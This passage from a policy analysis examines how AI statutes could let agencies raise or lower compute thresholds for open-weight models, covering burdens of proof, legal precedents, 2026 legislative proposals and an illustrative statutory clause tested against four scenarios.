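What the agency has to prove can vary just as much. Suppose an agency wants to lower a threshold from 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25. A statute might require it to prove any of these claims, which run roughly from easiest to hardest:

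- developers can now match older models with less compute
- some model between the two numbers has a dangerous skill
- that skill adds marginal risk, beyond what existing tools and information already allow
- the added risk is catastrophic and imminent
- no milder measure would prevent the harm

### Standards of proof from weakest to strongest

Courts have names for how convincing the proof must be.

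| Standard | In plain words | Where American law uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts point this way, though they may well mislead | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | The facts would lead a careful person to believe it | Arrests and search warrants |
| Substantial evidence | A reasonable person could believe it, even if another would not | Courts checking an agency's findings |
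| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No sensible doubt remains | Criminal convictions |

Preponderance of the evidence is the only standard of proof with an agreed number, just over 50 percent. Lawyers sometimes put clear and convincing evidence near 75 percent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90 percent or more, but judges mostly avoid figures.

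Substantial evidence is a slightly different kind of standard, because it tells a reviewing court how much to second-guess someone else's decision. So does the default test for ordinary federal rules, which asks whether the agency was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must look at the relevant data and give a sensible explanation to pass. Judges are especially reluctant to overrule an agency's scientific predictions. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what a statute means, but largely preserved deference to their findings of fact.

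If a statute doesn't mention a standard of proof, an agency could probably lower a threshold without showing that danger is more likely than not. Open-weight developers who want a higher standard have to get it written into the law.

### When tightening is worth the risk of a mistake

The right standard of evidence depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the models an agency wants to cover are dangerous. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, where the agency tightens the threshold and the models were harmless, and M the loss from a miss, where the agency leaves it unchanged and the models were dangerous.

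Tightening goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding still goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Tightening is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm (tightening unnecessarily) is as harmful as a miss (failing to tighten when needed), the agency should tighten when the probability that tightening is needed is above 1/2. This is the preponderance standard, which suits ordinary lawsuits because a wrong verdict is about equally bad for either side. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the agency should tighten when the probability is above 1/10. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, it should wait until the probability is above 9/10, which is close to the criminal standard.

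Open weights raise M, the harm done by a miss. Suppose a dangerous model does one unit of harm a month and the danger takes a month to notice. The developer of a closed model can then withdraw it, so a miss does 1 unit of harm. Copies of an open-weight model keep working until a defence, such as a vaccine or a software patch, makes the skill useless. If that takes nine months, a miss does 9 units of harm, and the break-even probability falls from 50 percent to 10 percent for an equally dangerous model.

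A temporary order lowers F. If F is 1 for a permanent order, it might be 0.25 for one that ends after six months, and with M at 9 the break-even probability falls to about 2.7 percent. This somewhat overstates the case for temporary orders, because M should include only the harm that the order prevents. Postponing a release by six months prevents less harm than a permanent order, unless someone uses the time to test the model or prepare a defence. F may also fall by less for a research group with six months of funding left, since it may never publish the model.

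F also depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. A false alarm that makes a developer write a transparency report does much less harm than one that blocks a release, so it makes sense for the burden of proof to rise as the duties get heavier.

The same arithmetic applies to a group of models if p is the share of them that are dangerous. Suppose lowering a compute threshold would cover 20 more models, one of them dangerous, so that p is 5 percent. Lowering it isn't worthwhile even when M is 9 times F, because the 19 false alarms total 19F and the one miss is only 9F. A reliable test for the dangerous skill would cover only the one dangerous model. Under this rule, such a test is therefore better than a lower compute threshold, provided somebody can run it in time.

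An agency should not apply the formula case by case, because it would have to choose M. If M is human extinction, almost any probability is high enough to justify tightening, and a hostile regulator could defend any threshold by imagining a bad enough disaster. A legislature can avoid this by weighing the two mistakes once and putting the resulting standard in the statute.

### Benzene and asbestos

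Safety regulators have faced heavy burdens of proof before. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a cancer-causing chemical, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. Four justices wrote in the main opinion that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. They explained that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be.

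OSHA then estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths among every 1,000 workers, and it brought back the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. OSHA could find the evidence it needed, but doing so took seven years. Two epidemiologists, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, later estimated that exposure above the stricter limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths.

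Under a similar rule, an AI agency could not lower a threshold just because nobody knows of a safe level of capability. That would protect open-weight developers from the argument most likely to be used against them, since it applies to every model. It would also delay a tighter threshold if the agency needed years to quantify the danger.

The EPA faced a heavier burden with asbestos. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned nearly all products containing it. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way to address an unreasonable risk, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The court found that the EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing and had skipped the options in between, such as warning labels. The court's criticism was reasonable for some products. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos shingles would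 have cost at least $23 million to save about a third of a life.

After that, the EPA completed no bans under the same provision until Congress rewrote the act in 2016. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable before considering costs. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the EPA finally banned the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

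The old act had another flaw, which may matter more for AI. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it generally had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it. By 2009, according to the GAO, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it started reviewing them in 1979. The 2016 rewrite let the EPA order tests more directly. An AI agency would have the same problem if it could test only models above the threshold but had to prove that models below it were dangerous. Requiring an agency to meet a heavy burden of proof is much fairer when it can get the evidence.

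### Lighter proof for temporary drug controls

American drug law sets a heavier burden for permanent decisions than for urgent ones. To control a new drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has to weigh eight factors, get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, and offer a hearing. The DEA cannot control the drug if the health department recommends against it.

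To issue a temporary order, the DEA has to find only that the order is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It considers three of the eight factors, all about abuse and the danger to public health, and gives 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it for one more while it works on a permanent one. Nobody can challenge the temporary order directly in court, though a criminal defendant can challenge it at trial.

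This fits the break-even rule. A temporary order does less harm if it is wrong, so the DEA needs less proof. But the expiry date may not protect developers as much as they hope. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily controlled every chemical relative of fentanyl, including substances nobody had yet made. Congress repeatedly extended the order, and in July 2025 it made the control permanent by statute. The deadline made Congress decide again, but it did not make the DEA complete the findings for permanent control of the whole class.

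A class-wide order, like a lower compute threshold, covers some harmless cases in order to catch dangerous ones before they appear. If an AI statute allowed temporary tightening, it would need to specify whether the agency can renew an order on the same evidence. Otherwise the agency could keep a six-month order in force for years on light evidence.

### The EU's reversed burden

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to pose systemic risk. To rebut the presumption, the developer must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" under Article 52 that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no such risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands.

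Below 10^25, the burden moves to the Commission, which can designate a model it finds equivalent to high-impact ones, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. *Legal Considerations* counts seven, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The act does not weight the criteria or set a standard of proof. A developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation.

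Neither route seems to have produced a published decision. That is weak evidence about how either would work, because the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only in August 2026, and a developer might prefer to comply with the duties than contest them. An open-weight group with a harmless model above the threshold has the most to gain from a rebuttal but probably the fewest lawyers to prepare one, while large companies that already publish safety frameworks have little to gain.

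A reversed burden of proof works well when the developer holds the best evidence, as it usually does before release. But tests can show that a model has a skill much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because a model that fails a test might pass with better prompts, tools or a little extra training. With open weights, the developer also has to account for what others could do by training the model further, so showing that the model refuses dangerous requests proves little. A strict regulator could reject nearly any rebuttal on these grounds.

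Some Annex XIII criteria also fit open-weight models poorly. The annex presumes that a model has a large impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. People who download the weights don't necessarily register with anyone. The Commission could still rely on benchmark scores, but it would know less about who uses an open model than about who uses a closed one.

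### Marginal risk as the thing to prove

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and a large group of co-authors, many of them supporters of open models, set out a way to assess how much risk a published model adds. An analyst would identify the threat, estimate how serious it already is without open models, look at existing defences, collect evidence of the added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. The researchers found that most studies of misuse skipped some of these steps, so existing research could not establish the added risk for most of the threats they examined.

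In its July 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, similarly compared the risks of open-weight models with those of closed models and other technology, such as internet search. The NTIA concluded that the evidence was too limited either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and be ready to act.

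Open-weight developers have a good case that an agency should have to prove marginal risk. If a library book helps a novice as much as a model does, covering the model prevents no harm, and the false alarm is as burdensome as any other. Requiring this proof also makes an agency say what it's comparing the model with, which a hostile regulator would find harder than pointing out that a model can discuss viruses.

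One objection is that proof may arrive after a model is released. The clearest evidence of marginal risk would be people using a published model to do harm they could not have done before, and by then nobody can recall it. An agency can instead test the model before release, or test a closed model with similar skills. But open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about 4 to 7 months, which leaves little time for a convincing study.

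The other objection is that comparing each model with earlier ones can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each new open model makes a novice 10 percent more likely to succeed at some dangerous task than the one before it. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the novice is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A statute can avoid this by comparing models with sources other than AI, as California's definition of catastrophic risk does, though developers will find that stricter.

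### What a laboratory trial can prove

Benchmarks measure only indirectly whether a model would help someone do harm. A more direct method is to give people real laboratory tasks and see whether AI helps them. In a trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet plus mid-2025 AI models, or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

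In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, the main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a separate analysis, the researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore plausibly be anything from a moderate reduction in success to a more than twofold increase.

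The main result is weak evidence either way because so few people succeeded. The AI group would have needed about 14 successes, nearly three times the other group's 5, for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a trial this size could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

The later estimate better illustrates what a burden of proof would do. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval closely, we can calculate roughly how likely each claim about AI help is to be true.

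| Claim the agency must prove | Rough probability | Strongest standard the evidence might meet |
|---|---|---|
| AI help raises the success rate at all | 85 percent | Clear and convincing |
| It raises success by at least half | 41 percent | Probable cause |
| It at least doubles success | 13 percent | Reasonable suspicion, at best |

The same trial could meet a demanding standard of proof or fail a modest one, depending on how much help from the AI the agency has to prove. A statute that requires "clear and convincing" proof of "any" marginal risk might be easier for an agency to satisfy than one that requires a preponderance of evidence for a "substantial" one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point for tightening the threshold is a 10 percent probability, and the 13 percent chance of a doubling would be just above it.

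A judge would probably discount these figures. The researchers ran the pooled analysis after seeing the main result, and success at a typical laboratory task is several steps away from a weapon. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, so its models were already old when the results came out, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. If only a trial like this could meet the burden of proof, the agency would always be arguing about the previous generation of models. Quicker tests give more current results but weaker evidence of what people can do in a laboratory, so a statute should probably let an agency combine both kinds of evidence.

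### Who decides, and when

Federal proposals in 2026 differed most over whether the government should have to convince a judge before or after it acts. They concerned orders against individual models, but a legislature could apply the same tests to threshold changes.

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. It had also banned the company from the Pentagon in February. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, senators asked the administration to identify the legal authorities it meant to use for such restrictions and the officials who decide on them. If senators have to ask this, developers can hardly know how much evidence the government needs to restrict a model.

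Anthropic's (2026) framework for regulating the largest developers would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. An agency would review these criteria at least yearly, with safeguards against too much discretion, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence the agency would need to change them.

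The framework is more specific about blocking models and offers several options for limiting the agency. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, and not on its own assessment of risk. Another would make the agency go to court for any remedy, except that in an emergency it could impose a provisional one that lapses unless a court upholds it.

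In October, Politico published a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

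Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin adds that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. This resembles the "least burdensome" test that defeated the asbestos ban.

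Calvin's complaint about the weighing is a little too strong, because a judge who reaches the weighing has already found that a catastrophe is imminent. The imminence requirement is a bigger problem for open weights. Someone who downloads a model might need a year to do harm with it, so the harm may not be imminent on the day of release, even though a court order would not work after that day.

In thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answers some of the criticism by comparing the power to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He wants protection against abuse but accepts that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. thezvi replies that AI mistakes may be irreversible, and that under workplace law the government can get a court order without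 first notifying the employer. Such an order can last at most five days, which weakens the precedent, but it shows that a judge can act first and hear the other side soon afterwards.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its rulemaking and emergency powers. But he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers, because a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them most easily. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will rewrite part of the draft.

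Senate negotiators were discussing nearly the opposite arrangement in September. Under the plan described in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, the Secretary of Commerce could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their models. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), had published no text.

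| Proposal | Who must prove what | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, one option | Agency: a listed violation | Before the remedy, or soon after a provisional one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department: imminent catastrophic risk from one of three sources | Before the model stops |
| Senate draft, September | Developer, on request: reasonable steps against harm | If the developer challenges a block |
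| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce: imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary finding | After an order takes effect |

The timing of court review determines who bears the risk of delay. If the government has to win first, a dangerous open-weight model could be public before the hearing. If the developer has to sue, a harmless model could come out too late to be useful, and a small group might run out of money while it waits. A provisional order that lapses without a judge's confirmation splits that risk more evenly. Of the options in Anthropic's framework, it is probably the one the framework's critics would find easiest to accept.

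*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, citing the newsletter Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, while pushing for public disclosure of risks. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, still hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Democrats will set the agenda in that Congress, but Trump suggested in September that existing law was enough, so any bill may need enough votes to override a veto.

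### The four test cases

Suppose a statute lets an agency lower a threshold of 10^26 operations under one of three burdens of proof. Under a heavy burden, the agency must prove that the newly covered models more likely than not add a significant marginal risk. Under a light burden, it needs only reasonable grounds, but the change expires after six months. Under a reversed burden, the agency can lower the threshold freely, and a developer can exempt its model by proving that it is harmless.

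The efficient model took 2 × 10^25 operations and has the same dangerous skill as an older model that took ten times as many. Under a heavy burden of proof, the agency can use tests of the older model to prove that the skill is dangerous, but it also has to prove that a smaller, unreleased model has it, which it could do only if it can order tests below the threshold. Even then, its evidence might cover one model among many harmless ones, and a court could reasonably find that the group as a whole poses no significant risk. Under a light burden, the agency could act on the older model's results and a credible report that a smaller model is close to having the skill. A reversed burden would cover the efficient model most reliably, because its developer could not honestly rebut the presumption.

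The ordinary model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so it is already above the threshold, and its developer needs the threshold to rise. If the heavy burden of proof applies to changes in either direction, the agency has to prove that models of this size are harmless before it can raise the threshold. That is close to impossible, so an outdated threshold would stay in place. A statute should therefore require less evidence to raise a threshold than to lower it, at least where the duties are light. A right of rebuttal would help if the developer could show that published models already do everything its own does. The EU's version might not help, because it is for exceptional cases and there may be hundreds of models like this one by 2029.

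The unlisted danger shows why the list of things to prove matters more than the standard of proof. If a statute covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Anthropic's draft does, even conclusive proof that a model is dangerously good at manipulating people would not count. A general test such as "significant risk of catastrophic harm" would let the agency use that proof. The agency would have little evidence at first because nobody has spent years studying the danger, so a light burden with an expiry date suits this case best. However, an evidentiary burden does not give the agency power to change the measure.

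The hostile regulator wants a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations to cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25, and it has no evidence of danger. A heavy burden of proof stops it, provided the judge examines the facts afresh instead of asking whether the agency's explanation is reasonable. A light burden probably doesn't, because government lawyers can nearly always describe some grounds for concern, though the order would end after six months if it couldn't be renewed on the same evidence. A reversed burden suits the hostile regulator very well, because it would both accuse the developer and judge the developer's rebuttal.

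A heavy burden of proof could also stop a hostile regulator while letting an honest one tighten the threshold, because the honest one would have test results. A statutory minimum for the threshold would constrain both. But with a compute threshold, the hostile regulator may be able to use the same results. If a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train is provably dangerous, the agency can argue for a threshold just below that, which would also cover a harmless model that took 6 × 10^25. The statute can close this gap by requiring the agency to prove that the danger is common among all the models it would newly cover, or by letting it cover only those that have the proven capability.

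## Combining the designs in one statute

A legislature can combine a size floor, a range, a burden of proof and an expiry date in one statute. Open-weight developers would then need to know whether an official could evade these limits. Economists have studied a similar problem in the telephone industry.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that companies could perform well under many kinds of regulation, provided that something restrained arbitrary action by officials. Without that restraint, companies would not make long-term investments. For the restraint to be credible, rules must limit the regulator's discretion, other constraints must make those rules hard to change, and courts or similar institutions must enforce both.

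### Why investors need the restraint

Once a telephone company has buried its cables, they are worth little for any other purpose. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain that the company will keep operating as long as its revenue covers its running costs, even if it never earns back the cost of the cables. A government can therefore win votes by forcing prices down to that level. Investors who expect this won't pay for the cables.

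Training a model is a similar bet. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on training and expects a release to bring in $60 million of business for its other services. If a new rule adds $40 million in costs after training, the developer will still comply and release the model, because the expected business exceeds the added costs, but it will lose $30 million overall. A developer that expected the rule would not have started, or would have kept the model closed so that it could adapt the service as the rules changed.

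The comparison with telephone companies no longer holds once a developer publishes its weights. A telephone company's cables remain subject to regulation for decades, but neither the developer nor the government can recall published weights. Open-weight developers are therefore most exposed to the regulator's decisions between committing money and publishing.

Spiller and Tommasi point out that the more a government limits its own power, the less it can adapt when technology changes. They conclude that rigid rules make sense when politicians' disagreements are larger than the shocks from technology and the economy, which they think was true of early utility regulation. In AI, both the disagreements and the shocks are large, so a statute needs rigid limits in some places and flexible ones in others.

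### An illustrative clause

The clause below, which is not from any bill, determines only which models a law covers. In the test cases, the rest of the law requires covered developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities and report the results 30 days before release. The NTIA made a similar recommendation in 2024, when it asked the federal government to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

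(a) Size floor. This Act does not apply to a developer whose revenue and spending on AI development were each below $100 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Only the legislature may change these amounts.

(b) Range. This Act covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency may by regulation set this number anywhere from 10^26 to 10^27. It may also by regulation cover any model that has a dangerous capability and was trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the regulation names the capability and provides a test for it.

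(c) Findings. To cover more models, the agency must find in writing that those models more likely than not add a significant risk, beyond what people could do without AI, of an event that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The event must involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, a model acting outside its developer's control, or another cause that the agency describes. Courts review these findings without deference. To cover fewer models, the agency need only give its reasons.

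(d) Temporary orders. If the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that a capability meets the test in (c), it may name the capability immediately by order. A court must decide any challenge within 30 days. The order lapses after 12 months unless a regulation or a new law confirms it, and the agency may not issue another on the same evidence.

(e) Review. By 1 March each year, the agency must publish a decision, with reasons, on whether this Act covers harmless models or misses dangerous ones, and what the agency will change. If the agency misses the date, anyone may ask a court to order a decision.

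(f) Published weights. No change under this section creates a duty for a developer in connection with weights it had already published for anyone to download. A regulation applies only to training that begins after the regulation is final. A temporary order, and a regulation that confirms it, also apply to models that are not yet public.

(g) Advance rulings. Before training a model, a developer may describe its plan and ask the agency whether this Act will cover the model. If the agency does not answer within 45 days, the answer is no. The answer binds the agency if training starts within a year and follows the plan, but temporary orders still apply to the model.

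### What each part is for

The floor in (a) exempts small groups, and no official can withdraw that exemption. It uses both revenue and spending so that a laboratory with billions from investors but no customers is still covered. Unlike SB 1047's dollar floor per model, which would have loosened over time, a floor on yearly spending will probably cover more companies each year.

Part (b) handles tightening and loosening separately. If the statute only set a range for the number, it couldn't stop a hostile regulator without also stopping an honest one. Under (b), the general number can't go below 10^26 operations. To cover smaller models, the agency has to identify the capability that makes them dangerous, and the regulation then covers only models with that capability. A harmless model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations isn't covered even if the agency proves that a smaller one is dangerous.

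Under a combined statute, any developer above the floor who trains a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has to run, in practice, the tests for each named capability to find out whether the law applies. Three short tests would be a small burden, but thirty would come close to being a separate legal duty.

The findings in (c) concern whether models add a risk, so the agency doesn't have to show that a disaster is likely. Comparing models with what people could do without AI keeps a gradual rise in risk from going unnoticed. Lowering the number after raising it also counts as covering more models and needs the same proof, which avoids the FRONTIER Act's uncertainty about repeal. The drawback is that the general number will tend to rise over time, although a named capability can still cover any model above 10^25.

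Part (d) follows the break-even rule but requires less proof because the order is temporary. The twelve-month limit is a compromise. Nearly half the major federal rules in the Cato Institute's sample took less than a year, so an agency that proposes its permanent rule on the same day as the order has a fair chance of finishing in time. A six-month limit would burden developers less, but orders would usually lapse before the agency could replace them.

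Under the review in (e), the agency must answer for both kinds of mistake, even when it decides to change nothing. The EU's experience with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP suggests that this requirement is worth including in the statute.

### Protecting weights that are already public

American law gives open-weight developers only partial protection from retroactive rules. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts presume a new statute does not attach new legal consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. But the court added that a law is not retroactive just because it upsets expectations based on earlier law. Without the special clause in part (f), a court could therefore decide that a duty to monitor, from next year, how people use a model published last year is not retroactive.

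The protection covers only the weights that were public at the time. If the developer trains the model further and publishes a new version, the new weights have to meet the rules then in force. A cloud company that rents out access to an old open-weight model is not protected, which seems right because the company can monitor its customers and switch the model off.

The protection strengthens the incentive to rush out a model before a new rule takes effect. This is a minor problem for ordinary changes, since they apply only to training that begins later. Temporary orders take effect without notice because the problem is serious when dangerous capabilities are involved.

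### Asking before training

US tax law already has a model for the advance ruling. A taxpayer who is unsure how the law treats a planned transaction can describe it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and ask for a private letter ruling. The ruling generally binds the IRS in its dealings with that taxpayer if the description was accurate and complete.

A ruling of this kind would help open-weight developers most in disputes over which computation counts. Before training, a developer could ask whether the computation used to generate text with another model would count toward its total. If the answer was no, a hostile regulator could not add that computation after training. If the agency published its answers with the company's secrets removed, groups that can't afford lawyers would also learn how it counts computation.

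Treating an agency's silence as a "no" stops the agency from delaying a project by ignoring the request. It could also exempt a very large model by accident if an understaffed office missed the deadline, so a legislature that adopts this rule has to fund the office well enough to respond on time.

Below 10^26 operations, the agency can issue a ruling before training that specifies which capabilities are on the list and which tests apply. The developer still has to accept some uncertainty about the results, because nobody can be sure in advance whether the model will have one of those capabilities.

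### The four test cases

Suppose the clause takes effect on 1 January 2027.

On 1 March 2028, tests show that a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon. The agency takes six weeks to check the results and names the capability by order on 15 April. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, the efficient model appears between July and October. It has the same capability from only 2 × 10^25 operations, but the order covers it, so its developer has to test it and report before publishing. A 12-month rulemaking would have ended in March 2029, five to eight months too late. The agency has until 15 April 2029 to finish its permanent rule. If the rule takes until October, developers can publish models with the capability for six months without any duty under the Act. The order also comes too late if somebody distils the closed model and publishes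 the result within the first six weeks.

The ordinary model needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and its developer wants to start training in June 2029. In its March 2028 review, the agency concludes that most models just above the threshold are harmless and proposes raising it from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The rule becomes final in March 2029. The developer asks for a ruling on 1 April, and by 16 May it has an answer or can rely on the agency's silence. If the agency had kept the threshold at 10^26, the law would have covered the model, but the developer would have known this before spending any money and could have budgeted for the tests and the 30-day wait.

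The statute does not list manipulation as a danger. For example, researchers might find in January 2028 that a closed model can talk large numbers of people into handing over their savings. The agency can treat this as "another cause" if it expects losses above $1 billion, and it issues an order on 1 February. An open-weight model with the same skill, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, arrives between May and August and falls under the order. The agency then has a year to prove that the added risk is significant, and it may well fail because few people have studied the subject. If the danger comes from heavy computation during use, the named test has to allow as much computation as a determined criminal could buy. If the open-weight model is the first to show the skill, the order comes after publication and cannot affect it. A harm that never reaches the figures in (c), such as a slow loss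 of trust in what people read, would not count.

The hostile regulator wants to cover a model that its developer trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and has not yet published. It cannot lower the general number, so on 1 June 2028 it issues a temporary order naming "advanced knowledge of chemistry" as a dangerous capability. A court has to rule by 1 July. "Reasonable grounds" is a low standard, so the order might survive. If it does, it will expire by 1 June 2029, when the regulator would need findings that hold up under a judge's fresh review of the evidence. In the meantime the developer has to run a test and wait 30 days, an inconvenience that shouldn't end the project. The burden is this small only if the duties are modest. If the law let the regulator block covered models, a year would be enough to ruin a small company.

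### All the designs side by side

The table gives the likely result of each design in the four cases. The rows on procedure and proof assume that an agency may either raise or lower the threshold.

| Design | Efficient model | Ordinary model | Unlisted danger | Hostile regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Missed until the legislature acts | Stopped |
| Fixed number and a $100 million cost floor | Missed | Exempt | Missed until the legislature acts | Stopped |
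| One tenth of the largest training run | Missed | Exempt | Missed | Stopped, unless it can miscount the largest run |
| Formula based on the best public model | Covered if the formula measures the dangerous skill | Exempt, but only after training | Missed | Can choose the benchmarks |
| Agency may change number and measure | Covered if the agency is quick | Exempt if the agency acts | Covered if the agency is quick | Succeeds |
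| Agency may set 10^25 to 10^27 | Covered, with many harmless models | Exempt if the agency acts | Covered, with many harmless models | Succeeds |
| Agency may only raise the number | Missed | Exempt if the agency acts | Missed | Stopped |
| Notice and comment | Covered if it comes a year or more after the warning | Exempt after about a year, if the agency acts | Probably missed at first | Delayed, but may use an emergency rule |
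| Legislature must approve | Probably missed | Covered until a vote | Missed until a vote | Needs a majority in both chambers |
| Legislature may reject | Covered after a further wait | Exempt after a further wait | Covered after a further wait | Succeeds if the president supports it |
| Heavy burden of proof | Missed unless the agency can order tests | Covered if raising the number needs the same proof | Missed while evidence is thin | Stopped |
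| Light burden, six-month limit | Covered | Exempt only for six months | Covered for six months | Succeeds for six months |
| Developer must prove safety | Covered | Covered unless the developer proves its case | Covered if the agency lowers the number | Succeeds |
| Illustrative clause | Covered if a closed model gives warning | Exempt if the agency acts, and known before training | Covered for a year, or longer with proof | Held to a year at most |

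The clause does better across the four cases than any single design, but it has gaps that the table doesn't show.

The lower limit of 10^25 operations will become outdated. Going from 2 × 10^26 operations to 10^25 is a twentyfold reduction, or a little over four halvings. If the computation needed for a given skill halves every 16 months, a developer could match the closed model of March 2028 with fewer than 10^25 operations by the end of 2033. If it halves every 8 months, that would happen in early 2031. After that, only the legislature could extend the law to such a model.

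An administration can also restrict models under other laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Commerce Department used export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, without due process. A limit on one agency's power over one threshold would not have prevented this. A legislature could make its AI statute the only basis for restricting a model on safety grounds, but it would then have to be confident that the statute covered every real emergency.

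Some developers are beyond the reach of the law. A company in another country can publish model weights without complying with the statute, and people everywhere can download them.

### How the clause compares with two real proposals

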